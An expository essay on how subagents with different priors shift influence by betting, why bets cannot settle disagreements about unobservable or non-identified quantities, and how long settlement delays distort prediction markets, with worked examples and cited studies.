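# Disagreements between subagents that betting cannot settle because the bets never pay out

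## How do bets between subagents shift influence?

Decision theory usually describes a decision-maker as having one set of probabilities and one set of goals. A decision-maker can also be described as a group of *subagents* that each have their own probabilities, and sometimes their own goals, and that jointly decide what the whole does. A subagent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before some piece of evidence arrives. Its *influence* is its share of control over the group's decisions, and the shares add up to one. Subagents with different priors can bet influence against one another, so that those who predict better gain influence. If no bet on a disagreement ever pays out, betting cannot settle it.

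Boards and financial markets clearly fit this description. The case for applying it to a single decision-maker starts from behaviour that one ranking of the options does not explain. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) imagined an eater who won't swap a pepperoni pizza for mushroom, but who, when holding mushroom, won't swap it for pepperoni. A committee of two members, each with a veto, would behave this way if one preferred pepperoni and the other mushroom. Wentworth argued that a committee whose members must all consent to a change can represent any preferences that do not run in a circle. His other example was a financial market, whose behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which an outsider cannot infer from prices.

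He later took part of this back. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and a co-author argued that members with vetoes can do better by signing a partly randomised contract that turns them into a single maximiser, so a committee may well not last. They note that this argument assumes the members hold the same beliefs. If beliefs differ, that contract may not appeal to everyone, but bets and insurance become possible.

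When a group has several priors, it is also unclear what the group as a whole believes. On the orthodox view, a rational believer has a *precise* probability, a single number, for each claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) opens by objecting that if 0.75 seems right for a rise of more than four degrees in global temperature by 2080, it is hard to say why 0.75001 would not be. The alternative is an *imprecise* probability, a range or set of numbers. For an urn of ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the rest blue or yellow in unknown proportion, a believer can give red a probability of one third and blue the range from zero to two thirds. The encyclopedia describes such a believer as a "credal committee", a set of probability functions that each represent one member's opinions.

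That committee has no shares of influence, so it learns very differently from subagents that bet. Under the standard rule, each member updates on the evidence separately and stays on the committee unless it had given the evidence a probability of zero. A member who gave the evidence a one-in-a-million chance counts afterwards for as much as one who expected it. When subagents bet, influence shifts toward those who gave the evidence a higher probability.

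### One bet, worked through

Suppose subagents A and B each hold half of the influence, and A gives some event a probability of 0.8 while B gives it 0.4. Each bets all its influence, splitting it between the event happening and not happening in proportion to its own probabilities. A therefore puts 0.4 on the event and 0.1 against it, while B puts 0.2 on it and 0.3 against it. Once the outcome is known, they divide the whole pot in proportion to what each bet on that outcome.

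| | Stake on the event | Stake against | Share if it occurs | Share if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.8) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.667 | 0.250 |
| B (0.4) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.333 | 0.750 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |

The price of the event is the fraction of the pot that backs it, here 0.6. This is also the average of the two probabilities, weighted by influence. If the event occurs, A's new share is 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6, or 0.667.

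Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on evidence, does the same sum. It multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the evidence, then divides by the total probability of the evidence. Take "A's probabilities are the right ones" as the hypothesis and A's influence as its prior probability, and the two calculations match term by term. With any number of subagents, the share of subagent $i$ after the event is

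$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,p_i}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j},$$

where $w_i$ is its old share, $p_i$ the probability it gave to the event, and the denominator is the price. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, proved both parts, the price as a weighted average and the movement of wealth by Bayes' rule, for prediction markets, in which traders buy and sell claims that pay out if an event happens. *Condorcet Markets* (2023) restates the special case of equal wealth, where the price is the plain average of beliefs.

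A stakes some of its influence against an event it thinks likely so that it cannot lose everything. At a price of 0.6, A considers the event underpriced and would maximise its expected share by staking everything on it, but a single failure would then leave it with no influence to stake again. The Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets, avoids this by maximising the expected *logarithm* of wealth, which makes ruin infinitely bad. Staking in proportion to belief gives the same bets as the Kelly criterion once the opposite stakes cancel, so that on balance A risks 0.25 on the event and B risks 0.167 against it. *Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) groups Kelly betting and, "arguably", Bayesian updating among techniques that maximise an expected logarithm.

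Both subagents want this bet because each expects, by its own probabilities, to finish with a 0.583 share of the influence. They cannot both be right, since the bet only transfers influence between them. Someone who gave the event a probability of 0.6 would expect neither to gain.

If A and B keep betting on the same kind of event without changing their probabilities, each occurrence doubles the ratio of A's influence to B's and each failure divides it by three. A therefore wins in the long run if the event happens more than about 61 percent of the time. If it happens 70 percent of the time, A's share goes to one and the price goes to 0.8, which is closer to the truth than B's 0.4 but still wrong. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* simulates the same effect with two traders who are both mistaken about the process that generates their incomes.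 It measures their errors by Kullback–Leibler divergence, roughly the average logarithmic penalty for using a belief in place of the true distribution. One trader's error was 0.073 and the other's 0.281, and after 100 periods the less mistaken trader held 92 percent of total consumption on average. Betting shifts influence to the less wrong subagent, but it does not make the group right if every subagent is wrong.

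A larger and more varied group does better. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 bettors with equal wealth and fixed beliefs, chosen at random between 0 and 1, who bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of one half. The price followed the observed frequency very closely over 150 rounds. After 15 rounds, when the event had occurred 10 times, wealth was concentrated among bettors whose beliefs were near two thirds. Its distribution almost exactly matched the beliefs of a Bayesian who had started by treating all frequencies as equally likely and had seen the same results.

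The price also has a guarantee that doesn't assume a true probability. Each forecast is scored by the natural logarithm of one over the probability it gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. The price's total score exceeds any one bettor's total by at most $\ln(1/w_i)$, where $w_i$ is that bettor's starting share. This limit is 0.69 for A or B, and 4.6 for one of a hundred bettors with equal shares. It holds however long the betting goes on, even if an adversary picks the outcomes, because a bettor's final share equals its starting share multiplied by $e$ to the power of the price's total minus the bettor's total, and no share can exceed one.

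How much influence shifts depends on how much the subagents bet. If A and B each made only half the Kelly bet, the price would still be 0.6, but A would have 0.583 after the event instead of 0.667. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that a bettor who makes a fixed fraction of the Kelly bet acts exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose belief lies between the first bettor's belief and the market price. When they simulated bettors who risked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept swinging with recent outcomes, and after 150 rounds wealth was spread far more evenly across beliefs than it would be under Bayes' rule.

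### Policies that serve several principals

A and B had to agree to set up a betting pool. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) showed that influence shifts in the same way without a pool, as long as the group picks a policy that is not wasteful by its members' own judgment. They studied an agent, such as a robot or a company, that acts for several *principals* with different priors and goals. Replacing the principals with subagents gives a model of one divided decision-maker.

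The agent takes actions and receives observations over a fixed number of steps, and remembers all of them. A policy tells it what to do after each possible history. Critch and Russell call a policy *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, where each principal judges by its own probabilities. An older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi covers principals who agree on the probabilities: the agent should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change. With different priors this fails. A policy is then Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights $w^1$ and $w^2$, it picks at every step $i$ an action that maximises

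$$w^1\,P^1(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{Do}(a_{<i}))\,E^1 \;+\; w^2\,P^2(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{Do}(a_{<i}))\,E^2 .$$

Here $E^j$ is the utility that principal $j$ expects from the action, by its own beliefs. The factor in front of it is the principal's weight at that step, which is its starting weight times the probability it gave to all the observations so far, given the actions taken. The "Do" notation means that the principal gains or loses weight only for what it predicted about the observations, not for how likely the actions were. Equivalently, the agent acts as a single maximiser whose prior mixes those of the principals. The theorem holds for more than two principals, and it does not fix the starting weights, which the principals have to bargain over.

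In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will either divide a cake equally between them or give all of it to one of them. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. Under an even split, each gets 20. If the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to the even split.

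Updating the weights produces this policy without an explicit bet. If the weights start at one half each, a red cake multiplies Alice's by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so after rescaling they are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for a split, so the robot gives it all to her. No fixed weights can produce this policy. If Alice's fixed weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever its colour, and at exactly one third or two thirds it is indifferent between these options. Critch and Russell check the cases and find that every fixed-weight policy leaves Alice or Bob with less than 27.

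The size of the disagreement matters too. If Alice had been only 60 percent sure the cake would be red and Bob 60 percent sure it would be green, a red cake would have moved the weights to 0.6 and 0.4. Giving Alice the whole cake would then have scored 18, less than splitting it. The robot would have shared the cake, because Alice and Bob each value a second half less than the first, and the shift in weights from such a mild disagreement is too small to make up for that.

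The gain from 20 to 27 is real only by the principals' own probabilities, which cannot all be correct. Whichever colour turns up, the bet produces a total utility of 30, whereas the split produces 40. An onlooker who thought red and green equally likely would say that each side had traded 20 for an expected 15. Critch and Russell deliberately judge the bet by the principals' own probabilities, because they want to know which joint arrangements (above all, shared AI systems) principals would agree to. For one person's subagents the choice is more debatable. Critch (2017) observes in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, that the shifting of weights has similar algebra to Bayesian updating but a different meaning. A subagent that forecasts badly loses some of the influence its *goals* had, and a person may reasonably doubt that being wrong about the colour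 of a cake should make one's wishes count for less. If the subagents share their goals and differ only in their priors, this worry doesn't arise, and the weights behave like ordinary probabilities of being right.

The theorem also assumes that the principals know one another's priors and still don't want to change their own. Otherwise Alice would treat Bob's eagerness to bet on green as evidence. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which fully rational bettors who treat the price as information should, in theory, not bet at all. Bets can therefore only address disagreements that remain after the subagents have learned one another's views.

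### Convergence, and what it requires

These results raise the hope that a group of subagents that bets for long enough will come to act on the beliefs of its best predictor, even if their priors started far apart. Economists have studied a similar conjecture, that markets move wealth to traders with accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that, other things equal, this holds for traders who learn by Bayes' rule and have not ruled out the truth, provided that the market is *complete*, meaning that traders can buy and sell claims on every contingency. In incomplete markets it can fail. Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, gave a counterexample to one of their theorems, which states a condition under which a trader's share of wealth falls to zero. The simple case, with fixed beliefs and equally patient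 traders, does not depend on that theorem, since QuantEcon derives it directly from the law of large numbers.

Even when bets pay out, influence may not converge on one subagent. If an event happens half the time and two subagents give it probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, they are equally wrong, and influence swings back and forth between them indefinitely. Convergence also takes more than one disagreement. If A gave an observation twice the probability that B did, A's influence relative to B's doubles, then stays the same until they assign different probabilities to another observation.

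Bets shift influence only if the subagents give different probabilities to something that the group then observes. Critch and Russell derive Harsanyi's fixed weights as the special case in which the principals share all their beliefs. But their formula multiplies each principal's weight only by the probability that principal gave to the observations, so the weights also stay fixed whenever the principals agree on those probabilities. If the robot cannot tell red from green, Alice is still 90 percent sure of red and Bob of green, but the robot never observes the colour. Both weights stay at one half, and the robot cuts the cake down the middle.

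## Why can no bet settle a disagreement about something unobservable?

Alice and Bob can never win influence by betting on what the robot that cannot tell red from green will see, because they both expect it to see the same things. Two sets of beliefs are *observationally equivalent* when they agree on the probability of every possible observation. Alice's and Bob's beliefs are observationally equivalent for this robot, however strongly they disagree about colour.

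The rule for moving influence shows what follows. It divides every subagent's share by the same price, so the price drops out of the ratio between two shares. After $n$ observations,

$$\frac{w_A^{(n)}}{w_B^{(n)}} = \frac{w_A}{w_B}\times\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p_A(o_t\mid o_{<t})}{p_B(o_t\mid o_{<t})},$$

where $p_A(o_t\mid o_{<t})$ is the probability that A gave to observation $t$ in the light of the earlier ones. The fraction inside the product is the *likelihood ratio*. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, derive the same equation for the wealth of traders in a simple market. If A and B are observationally equivalent, every likelihood ratio is 1. Multiplying by 1 a million times leaves their relative influence where it started.

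A and B could try to bet directly on the hidden claim, but someone would have to pick the winner from observations alone. The bet would therefore be a rule that sets, for each possible observation, who pays whom and how much. Since A and B agree on how likely each observation is, they calculate the same average payment under any such rule. If one expects to gain, the other expects to lose the same amount, so they never both have a reason to accept.

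The pair can still gain influence from other subagents or lose it to them. Suppose A holds 0.3 of the influence, B 0.1 and C 0.6, and that A and B give an event a probability of 0.9 while C gives it 0.3. If the event occurs, the shares become 0.5, 0.167 and 0.333. A and B have both gained influence from C, but A still has three times as much as B. Betting can move influence between groups of equivalent subagents, but it can't change the ratios within a group.

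### When the evidence shows only a total

Suppose a mill and a farm both discharge nitrate into a river, and a gauge downstream measures only the total. Subagent A attributes 90 percent of the total to the mill, whatever the total is, and B attributes 10 percent. Both expect a total of 4 tonnes a year, so A's estimate for the mill is 3.6 tonnes and B's is 0.4. The gauge then shows 10 tonnes. A's estimate rises to 9 tonnes and B's to 1, so the gap between them widens from 3.2 tonnes to 8.

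A low reading would have narrowed the gap. If the total had been 1 tonne, for example, the gap would have shrunk to 0.8 tonnes. But A and B agree on how likely each reading is, so both calculate that the gap will average 3.2 tonnes after the reading, the same as before, however accurate the gauge is.

Statisticians say that the total is *identified* and the split is not. A quantity is identified if no two values of it give the same probabilities to everything one might observe. Write $T$ for the total, $f$ for the mill's fraction of it and $D$ for the gauge readings. The readings depend on $T$ alone, so Bayes' rule gives

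$$p(T,f\mid D)\;\propto\;p(D\mid T)\,p(T)\,p(f\mid T),\qquad\text{and so}\qquad p(f\mid T,D)=p(f\mid T).$$

No reading changes a subagent's opinion about how a given total is split. Poirier (1998) writes in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* that Bayesian analysis of a nonidentified model is always possible if the prior is proper, meaning that its probabilities add up to one, but that the data will leave the probabilities for some quantities unchanged.

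Unlimited data would not help either. In the river, the gauge readings show only that the mill's discharge is between 0 and 10 tonnes, a range known as the *identified set*. Suppose A is 95 percent sure that the mill's fraction is between 85 and 95 percent, and B is as sure that it is between 5 and 15 percent. A will then report 8.5 to 9.5 tonnes, and B 0.5 to 1.5. Both ranges fit the data, and they do not overlap. A's range is narrower than the identified set only because of A's prior. Moon and Schorfheide (2012) proved in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* that in large samples a Bayesian's most probable range for a partly identified quantity leaves out parts of the estimated identified set, whereas conventional confidence ranges extend beyond its edges.

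Some Bayesians have seen no problem with a lack of identification. San Martín and González (2010) review a long dispute over it, in which the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1971 quoted the claim that it causes "no real difficulty" for the Bayesian approach. This is fair for one person with one prior, who still ends up with a probability for every claim. A group with several priors has more trouble, because it hoped to use data to choose among them.

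A prior can also link the hidden quantity to the visible one. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, describe situations in which the prior makes a parameter identified in Bayesian theory although conventional statistics counts it as unidentified. The river is a weaker case of this. If the gauge reads 10 tonnes, a subagent who believes that the farm can never discharge more than 1 tonne concludes that the mill discharged at least 9, while a subagent who believes that the mill can never discharge more than 1 tonne concludes that the farm discharged at least 9. If the two gave the same probability to each total, the reading shifts no influence between them and does not test either belief about the limit.

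Giving some weight to an assumption that would fix the split doesn't help either. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) examines a statistician who does this and lets the data adjust the weights. In some models, no possible dataset changes the ratio between the weight of the assumption and the weight of the model without it. In others, data can drive the weight of a false assumption to zero for some true values of the parameters, but for other values the false assumption keeps a positive weight however much data arrives.

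*Rational Polarization* (Loh and Phelan, 2016) uses the example of a Keynesian and a Neoclassical economist who disagree about a government stimulus. Output is a score of 0, 1 or 2, with one point if the economy was strong and one if the stimulus worked. Suppose one subagent gives a strong economy a probability of 0.7 and a working stimulus 0.3, while the other gives them 0.3 and 0.7. If the score is 1, the first raises its probability of a strong economy from 0.7 to 0.845, and the second lowers its own from 0.3 to 0.155. The same evidence has moved them further apart, but they had no reason to bet on the score, because both had given a score of 1 a probability of 0.58 and each of the other scores 0.21.

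In Loh and Phelan's model, if scores of 1 are common enough, people who start with opposed views can each become certain of their own story as results keep arriving. This happens partly because they revise their two probabilities after every result and start afresh from the new numbers, which Loh and Phelan acknowledge is not strictly Bayesian. A subagent who kept track of the combinations ("strong economy, useless stimulus" and its opposite) would hold the odds between two stories fixed as long as they predicted the same results. It would stop at 0.845 or 0.155, so the disagreement would still be permanent but would not grow into certainty.

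### What the theorem on merging opinions covers

In 1962, the statisticians Blackwell and Dubins proved a theorem about two people who see the same evidence and start with different priors, but who agree on which events have probability zero. Liang illustrates it in the lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* with a coin of unknown bias. After enough flips, two such people give nearly the same probability to every event about future flips, for example that more than half of them will land heads. Their probabilities become close for all such events at once, and each person is certain in advance that this will happen.

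The condition about zero probabilities is necessary. Someone who is completely sure that the coin is fair will still expect half of the later flips to be heads after seeing a thousand heads in a row.

Once their predictions merge, subagents also stop gaining influence from one another. Suppose A and B start with equal influence. A treats every bias as equally likely, and B leans toward heads, with a probability density of $2x$ for a bias of $x$. After $n$ flips with $k$ heads, the ratio of B's influence to A's has been multiplied by $2(k+1)/(n+2)$. If 80 percent of flips land heads, this factor approaches 1.6, so B's share rises from a half toward about 62 percent and levels off. By then both predict heads with a probability close to 0.8, so they have almost nothing left to bet on. In the first section, A and B never changed their probabilities, and one of them ended up with all the influence.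 Subagents who learn and meet the theorem's condition all keep some influence, along with any views they hold about what lies behind the observations.

The theorem does not constrain those views because its conclusion is about future observations. A detector that lights up every time may be a perfect detector next to its target, or one wired backwards with no target nearby. Liang makes this point with two states of the world and two signals. People who favour different explanations of an endless run of identical signals agree perfectly about the next one, and the theorem requires no further agreement.

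To learn the hidden state itself, people also need identification. The usual models get it by assuming that everyone knows how often each signal appears in each state. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) asked what happens if people slightly doubt this. In their example, two people start with probabilities of one third and two thirds for one of the states. Suppose the state is whether a contaminant is present, and the signals are positive and negative test results. A is 99 percent sure that, within one point, 70 percent of results are positive if the contaminant is present and 30 percent if it is absent. B is as sure that the figures are 75 and 25 percent, also within one point. Each leaves a 1 percent chance that the true rate in either state could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

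The table gives their final beliefs after an unlimited number of tests. The last column shows the result of applying the betting rule to the same numbers, with A and B starting with equal influence.

| Share of positive results | A's probability that it is present | B's probability that it is present | Gap | A's influence to B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | nearly 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | about 1,650 to 1 |
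| 75% | 0.33 | nearly 1 | 0.67 | about 1 to 3,300 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 to 1 |

If 70 percent of the tests are positive, A takes this as proof that the contaminant is present. B had expected 75 percent, so B concludes that the test is worthless and goes back to the prior of two thirds. The gap between their probabilities is never less than one third, even if the 1 percent doubt and the one-point margin shrink toward zero, provided that the two expected rates remain further apart than the width of the margin. Each person is almost certain that they will learn the truth and the other will not.

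Acemoglu and colleagues proved that for every model in which people are sure what the signals mean, some arbitrarily small doubt has this effect. In the family of cases they characterise fully, agreement breaks down if the doubt has a "heavy tail", meaning that large errors about the signal rates are not vastly less likely than small ones. It survives if the tail is thin, as with the familiar bell curve. They also found that the two people's beliefs come close together for a long time before diverging, so we can infer little from the result about moderate amounts of evidence.

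The doubt is reasonable, because a person without it behaves oddly. Someone who is certain that the contaminant yields 70 percent positives, and who then sees only positives, grows more confident that it is present but still expects 30 percent of the next results to be negative. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for traces of a secret nuclear programme. Residue at three sites would be strong evidence of one, but residue in every building in the country would make a sensible inspector suspect the instruments.

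The people in their model learn but do not bet, and the last column of the table shows that bets would repair some of the damage. A expected 70 percent and B did not, so a result of 70 percent gives A almost all of the influence, and the group acts as if the contaminant is present. At 60 percent, which neither expected, neither gains influence and the disagreement stays. But even at 70 percent, a subagent who thought that positives make up 70 percent of results when the contaminant is *absent*, and who mirrored A's beliefs in every other way, would win exactly as much influence as A and draw the opposite conclusion.

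### A market that nobody can open

In economic terms, an unobservable claim is a missing market. Accurate traders displace inaccurate ones only if they can bet against them on the point where they differ, which is always possible in a complete market. The contaminant may be present or absent and the next test positive or negative, which makes four combinations, but traders can buy contracts only on the test result. An observer could use the prices of those contracts to work out how likely a trader thinks a positive result is, but not how the trader divides that probability between "present" and "absent".

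Coury and Sciubba (2006), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, made this idea precise. They call two sets of beliefs "effectively identical" for a trader if swapping one for the other would change no price and no one's consumption. In a complete market, no other beliefs are effectively identical to a trader's own. When there are at least two fewer independent claims than possible contingencies, as in the example, such beliefs always exist. If these gaps recur forever and no contingency is close to impossible, some of those beliefs never merge with the truth. A trader who prospers forever could hold any of them, so an observer cannot infer from a trader's survival that the trader's beliefs are accurate.

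Those beliefs make no difference to the market, but Coury and Sciubba's other main result is that wrong beliefs sometimes do. They start with two identical traders who know the truth and have no reason to trade with each other. They then make one slightly less patient and give her wrong beliefs, chosen so that the two still have no reason to trade. She keeps her wealth indefinitely, and prices would change if she learned the truth. In a complete market, she would eventually lose her wealth because she is both less patient and less accurate. Blume and Easley found that survival in incomplete markets can also depend on a trader's attitude to risk.

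These results prove that inaccurate traders can survive, but not that they usually do, and the second result requires the trader to have specially chosen beliefs. The markets in these models are also less severely incomplete than a market among subagents who disagree about something unobservable. In the models, everyone eventually sees which contingency has occurred, so an exchange could list the missing claim, whereas no exchange could list a claim on a contingency that nobody ever sees.

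### Idle and valued disagreements

Many disagreements of this kind don't matter, because no decision depends on them. Alice and Bob's dispute about the colour of a cake doesn't matter if the robot cannot see colour and neither of them cares about it. A and B's dispute about the river doesn't matter to a council that only has to decide whether the water is safe to swim in, because the council can decide that from the total.

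The river dispute starts to matter when somebody proposes closing the mill. A then expects the total to fall from 10 tonnes to 1, and B expects it to fall to 9. But closing the mill would also show who was right. A and B make the same predictions only while the mill stays open, so their disagreement is about the result of an action the group has not yet taken.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that in most economic situations people care about a hidden parameter that determines their payoff, not about the frequency of signals. They are right that the parameter matters more, but their examples are the effect of a policy if a government adopts it and the dividend an asset will pay, both of which eventually become observable. A quantity that affects what happens to the group usually leaves some observable evidence, and subagents can bet on that evidence.

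The disagreements that remain are about things that the group cares about for their own sake and will never observe. Suppose A and B agree on every movement and nerve signal a crab will produce in boiling water, but A thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the crab feels pain, and B thinks 0.1. Both count its pain as a loss of 5 and stunning it first as a loss of 1. Stunning is worthwhile if the probability of pain is above 0.2, so A would stun the crab and B would not. If the group averages their probabilities, weighted by influence, it stuns the crab whenever A has more than one eighth of the influence.

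When subagents disagree about something observable, their starting shares matter less as bets pay out. Bets about something unobservable never pay out, so the starting shares decide every case permanently. The exception is a view, such as one about crabs, that follows from a wider theory with observable consequences elsewhere, because the subagents can bet on those consequences.

Influence may also move for reasons that have nothing to do with crabs. Suppose A starts with a share of 0.1, so that the group's probability of pain is 0.18 and it does not stun. A then gives rain a probability of 0.8, B gives it 0.4, and it rains. A's share rises to 0.18, the group's probability of pain rises to 0.25, and the group starts stunning crabs because A forecast the rain better than B. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether skill at forecasting rain is evidence of good judgment about crabs. If it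 isn't, the problem is that there are too few subagents. Suppose instead there were four, one for each combination of views on rain and crabs, and the two views on crabs started with the same relative shares in both rain camps. The rain would then move influence between the rain camps but leave the probability of pain at 0.18.

Disagreements that are both permanently unobservable and relevant to a decision are probably a small part of all disagreements, since most hidden things matter to people through their effects. The clearest examples are disagreements about what other creatures experience. Others concern how two possible outcomes of one choice are linked, such as how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it, because only one of the outcomes ever happens. These disagreements could still matter a lot in particular decisions. A mistake about what crabs experience matters little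 when a household cooks one crab, but much more when a fishery makes the same choice for millions. No later evidence will correct the shares of influence that the fishery's subagents started with.

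## What happens when a bet settles only after a very long time?

A bet on sea level in a hundred years will eventually settle, unlike a bet on what a crab feels, but the wait still causes problems. People who bet money give up what it could have earned elsewhere. Subagents who bet influence avoid that loss, but their influence shifts only after the group has made the decisions that depended on the answer.

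### Money that is locked up

Suppose a contract pays one dollar in 100 years if some event has happened by then, and a trader thinks the event has a 5 percent chance. If she can earn 2 percent a year elsewhere, a dollar invested today grows to $7.24 by the time the contract settles. By her estimate the contract pays 5 cents on average, so buying it beats investing elsewhere only if its price is below about 0.7 cents. Betting against the event costs one dollar minus the price and pays 95 cents on average, so it beats investing elsewhere only if the price is above about 87 cents. Between those two prices she does better to invest elsewhere, even though she thinks almost every price in that range is wrong.

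The sum that would grow to one dollar by the settlement date is $D$, here 0.138. A trader who gives the event probability $q$ buys the contract at prices below $qD$ and bets against the event at prices above $1-(1-q)D$. Between these prices, the trader does neither. This range is $1-D$ wide for every $q$, so its width depends only on the wait and the interest rate.

| Years to settlement | Trader with 5% buys below | Bets against above | Gap needed for two traders to bet |
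|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.049 | 0.069 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.041 | 0.221 | 0.22 |
| 35 | 0.025 | 0.525 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.869 | impossible |

The last column shows how far apart two traders' probabilities must be before they will bet with each other. Together they must put up the dollar that the winner will collect. The one who favours the event contributes at most $q_1D$ and the other at most $(1-q_2)D$, and these add up to a dollar only if $q_1-q_2$ is at least $1/D-1$, which is the interest a dollar would have earned by the time the bet settles. Past 35 years that interest exceeds a dollar, so even two traders who are certain of opposite outcomes would rather buy bonds than bet.

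A trader can also sell early. If she expects others to notice a pricing error within a year, she might buy at 0.03 and sell at 0.05. But whoever buys from her has to make the same calculation, and somebody has to hold the contract until it settles.

The range of prices at which a trader won't bet is lopsided. If she gives an event a 5 percent chance, the range extends 82 points above her probability but only 4 points below it, because correcting a price that is too high means staking most of a dollar to win a little. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) reviews an analysis by Antweiler, which concludes that this asymmetry pulls prices toward one half. It also cites Page and Clemen's study of more than 500,000 trades on the exchange Intrade, which found that likely events were underpriced and unlikely ones overpriced when settlement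 was far off. Some of that pattern may arise because traders know less about distant events.

In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) tried to separate the two causes using contracts whose outcomes were hardly in doubt. On the prediction market Polymarket, traders could buy a contract that paid a dollar if Jesus Christ did not return in 2025. For months it cost about 96 cents. A buyer who was practically certain of winning could still have refused to pay more, because 4 cents was about a year's interest on the money. From many such contracts, Gebele and Matthes estimated that traders wanted a return of roughly 3 to 7 percent a year for locking up their money. Near-certain contracts tended to look more underpriced the further off they settled, and correcting prices for this return removed between 48 and 88 percent of that tendency. The estimates may be somewhat high,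 since a little real doubt about the outcomes would also have lowered the prices.

### Paying interest on stakes

If the exchange pays the same 2 percent interest on stakes that traders could earn elsewhere, the range of prices at which a trader won't bet disappears. A trader who gives the event a 5 percent chance then buys at any price below 0.05 and bets against it at any price above. Lending traders part of their stake back, as the play-money site Manifold has done, is a weaker remedy. Zero Expectation's *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* points out that the loan is always smaller than the stake, so it removes only part of the cost of tying up money.

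An exchange can also return money that a trader can no longer lose. If exactly one of three candidates will win, a bet against the first and a bet against the second together pay at least a dollar. Holding both is the same as holding a dollar and a bet on the third. In some markets, Polymarket lets traders exchange the two bets for the dollar and the bet on the third, so only that last bet has to wait for settlement. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts in these markets traded closer to a dollar, especially when there were many candidates.

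The two largest prediction markets now pay interest. Kalshi started in October 2024 at 4.05 percent a year on open positions as well as idle cash, and its current rate is 3.50 percent. Polymarket followed in September 2025, and its terms offer 4 percent, paid from its own treasury, on thirteen listed events, the most distant being the 2028 US presidential election. Both platforms calculate interest on a position's current value. If a trader pays 50 cents for a contract and its price falls to 25, her interest halves, even if she turns out to be right.

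Few long contracts have settled since then, so Maresca tested the policy of paying interest in a simulation. He ran 400 small markets, each with ten traders played by a language model, on events whose true probability he had set at 5 or 95 percent. Traders could also put money into a safe asset at 4 percent a year or a risky one that returned 10 percent on average. When settlement was two years away instead of four days, the average error of the final price rose from 2.0 to 2.8 points, and paying interest at the safe rate lowered it to 2.1. Participation changed much more. Traders kept 75 percent of their wealth in the market when it settled in four days, 17 percent when it settled in two years, and 62 percent when the two-year market paid interest.

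The price errors were far smaller than the 6 points that Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model predicted. Traders correct only errors that fall outside the band, so prices may be well inside it. It is also unclear how closely human traders would behave like these simulated ones, and a two-year wait is much shorter than a century.

Evidence from real markets is weaker. Contracts on near-certain outcomes trade closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket, as expected if paying interest works, but the platforms also differ in their users, fees and rules. Gebele and Matthes saw no clear break in Polymarket's prices after its 4 percent programme began. They also explain that the programme could backfire, because a trader who holds both sides of a listed market earns 4 percent without taking a view on the outcome, and may then demand more than 4 percent to bet in markets that pay no interest.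 They found no clear sign of this in the data.

Interest has not shifted these platforms toward long-term bets. According to Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026), combined monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, mostly because of sports. Sports made up about four fifths of trading in June and July, when the World Cup took place. The value of open positions is much smaller, having passed $1 billion in April, according to Chepkova's *Prediction Market Open Interest Hits $1B* (2026), which also reported that sports, geopolitical and election markets were keeping money committed for weeks or months.

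Even a perfect interest scheme would only make the price reflect traders' current beliefs, weighted by their current wealth. It would not show which of them is right about the next century.

### Influence that arrives after the decision

Subagents cannot earn interest on influence, and the weighting rule does not require them to set any aside for a bet, because it changes their shares only when an observation arrives. Until a distant bet settles, a subagent can use its whole share to vote and to bet on nearer questions. If a group held stakes in escrow, the lock-up problem would return, because subagents could not vote with the influence they had staked.

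When the group makes a decision, it weights its subagents by shares that reflect only the observations so far. Those shares don't yet account for the probability each subagent gave to a later answer, so the answer has no effect on the weights used in decisions before the bet settles.

The group can't anticipate the shift either. As with the bet in the first section, anyone who shares the group's probability expects neither side to gain.

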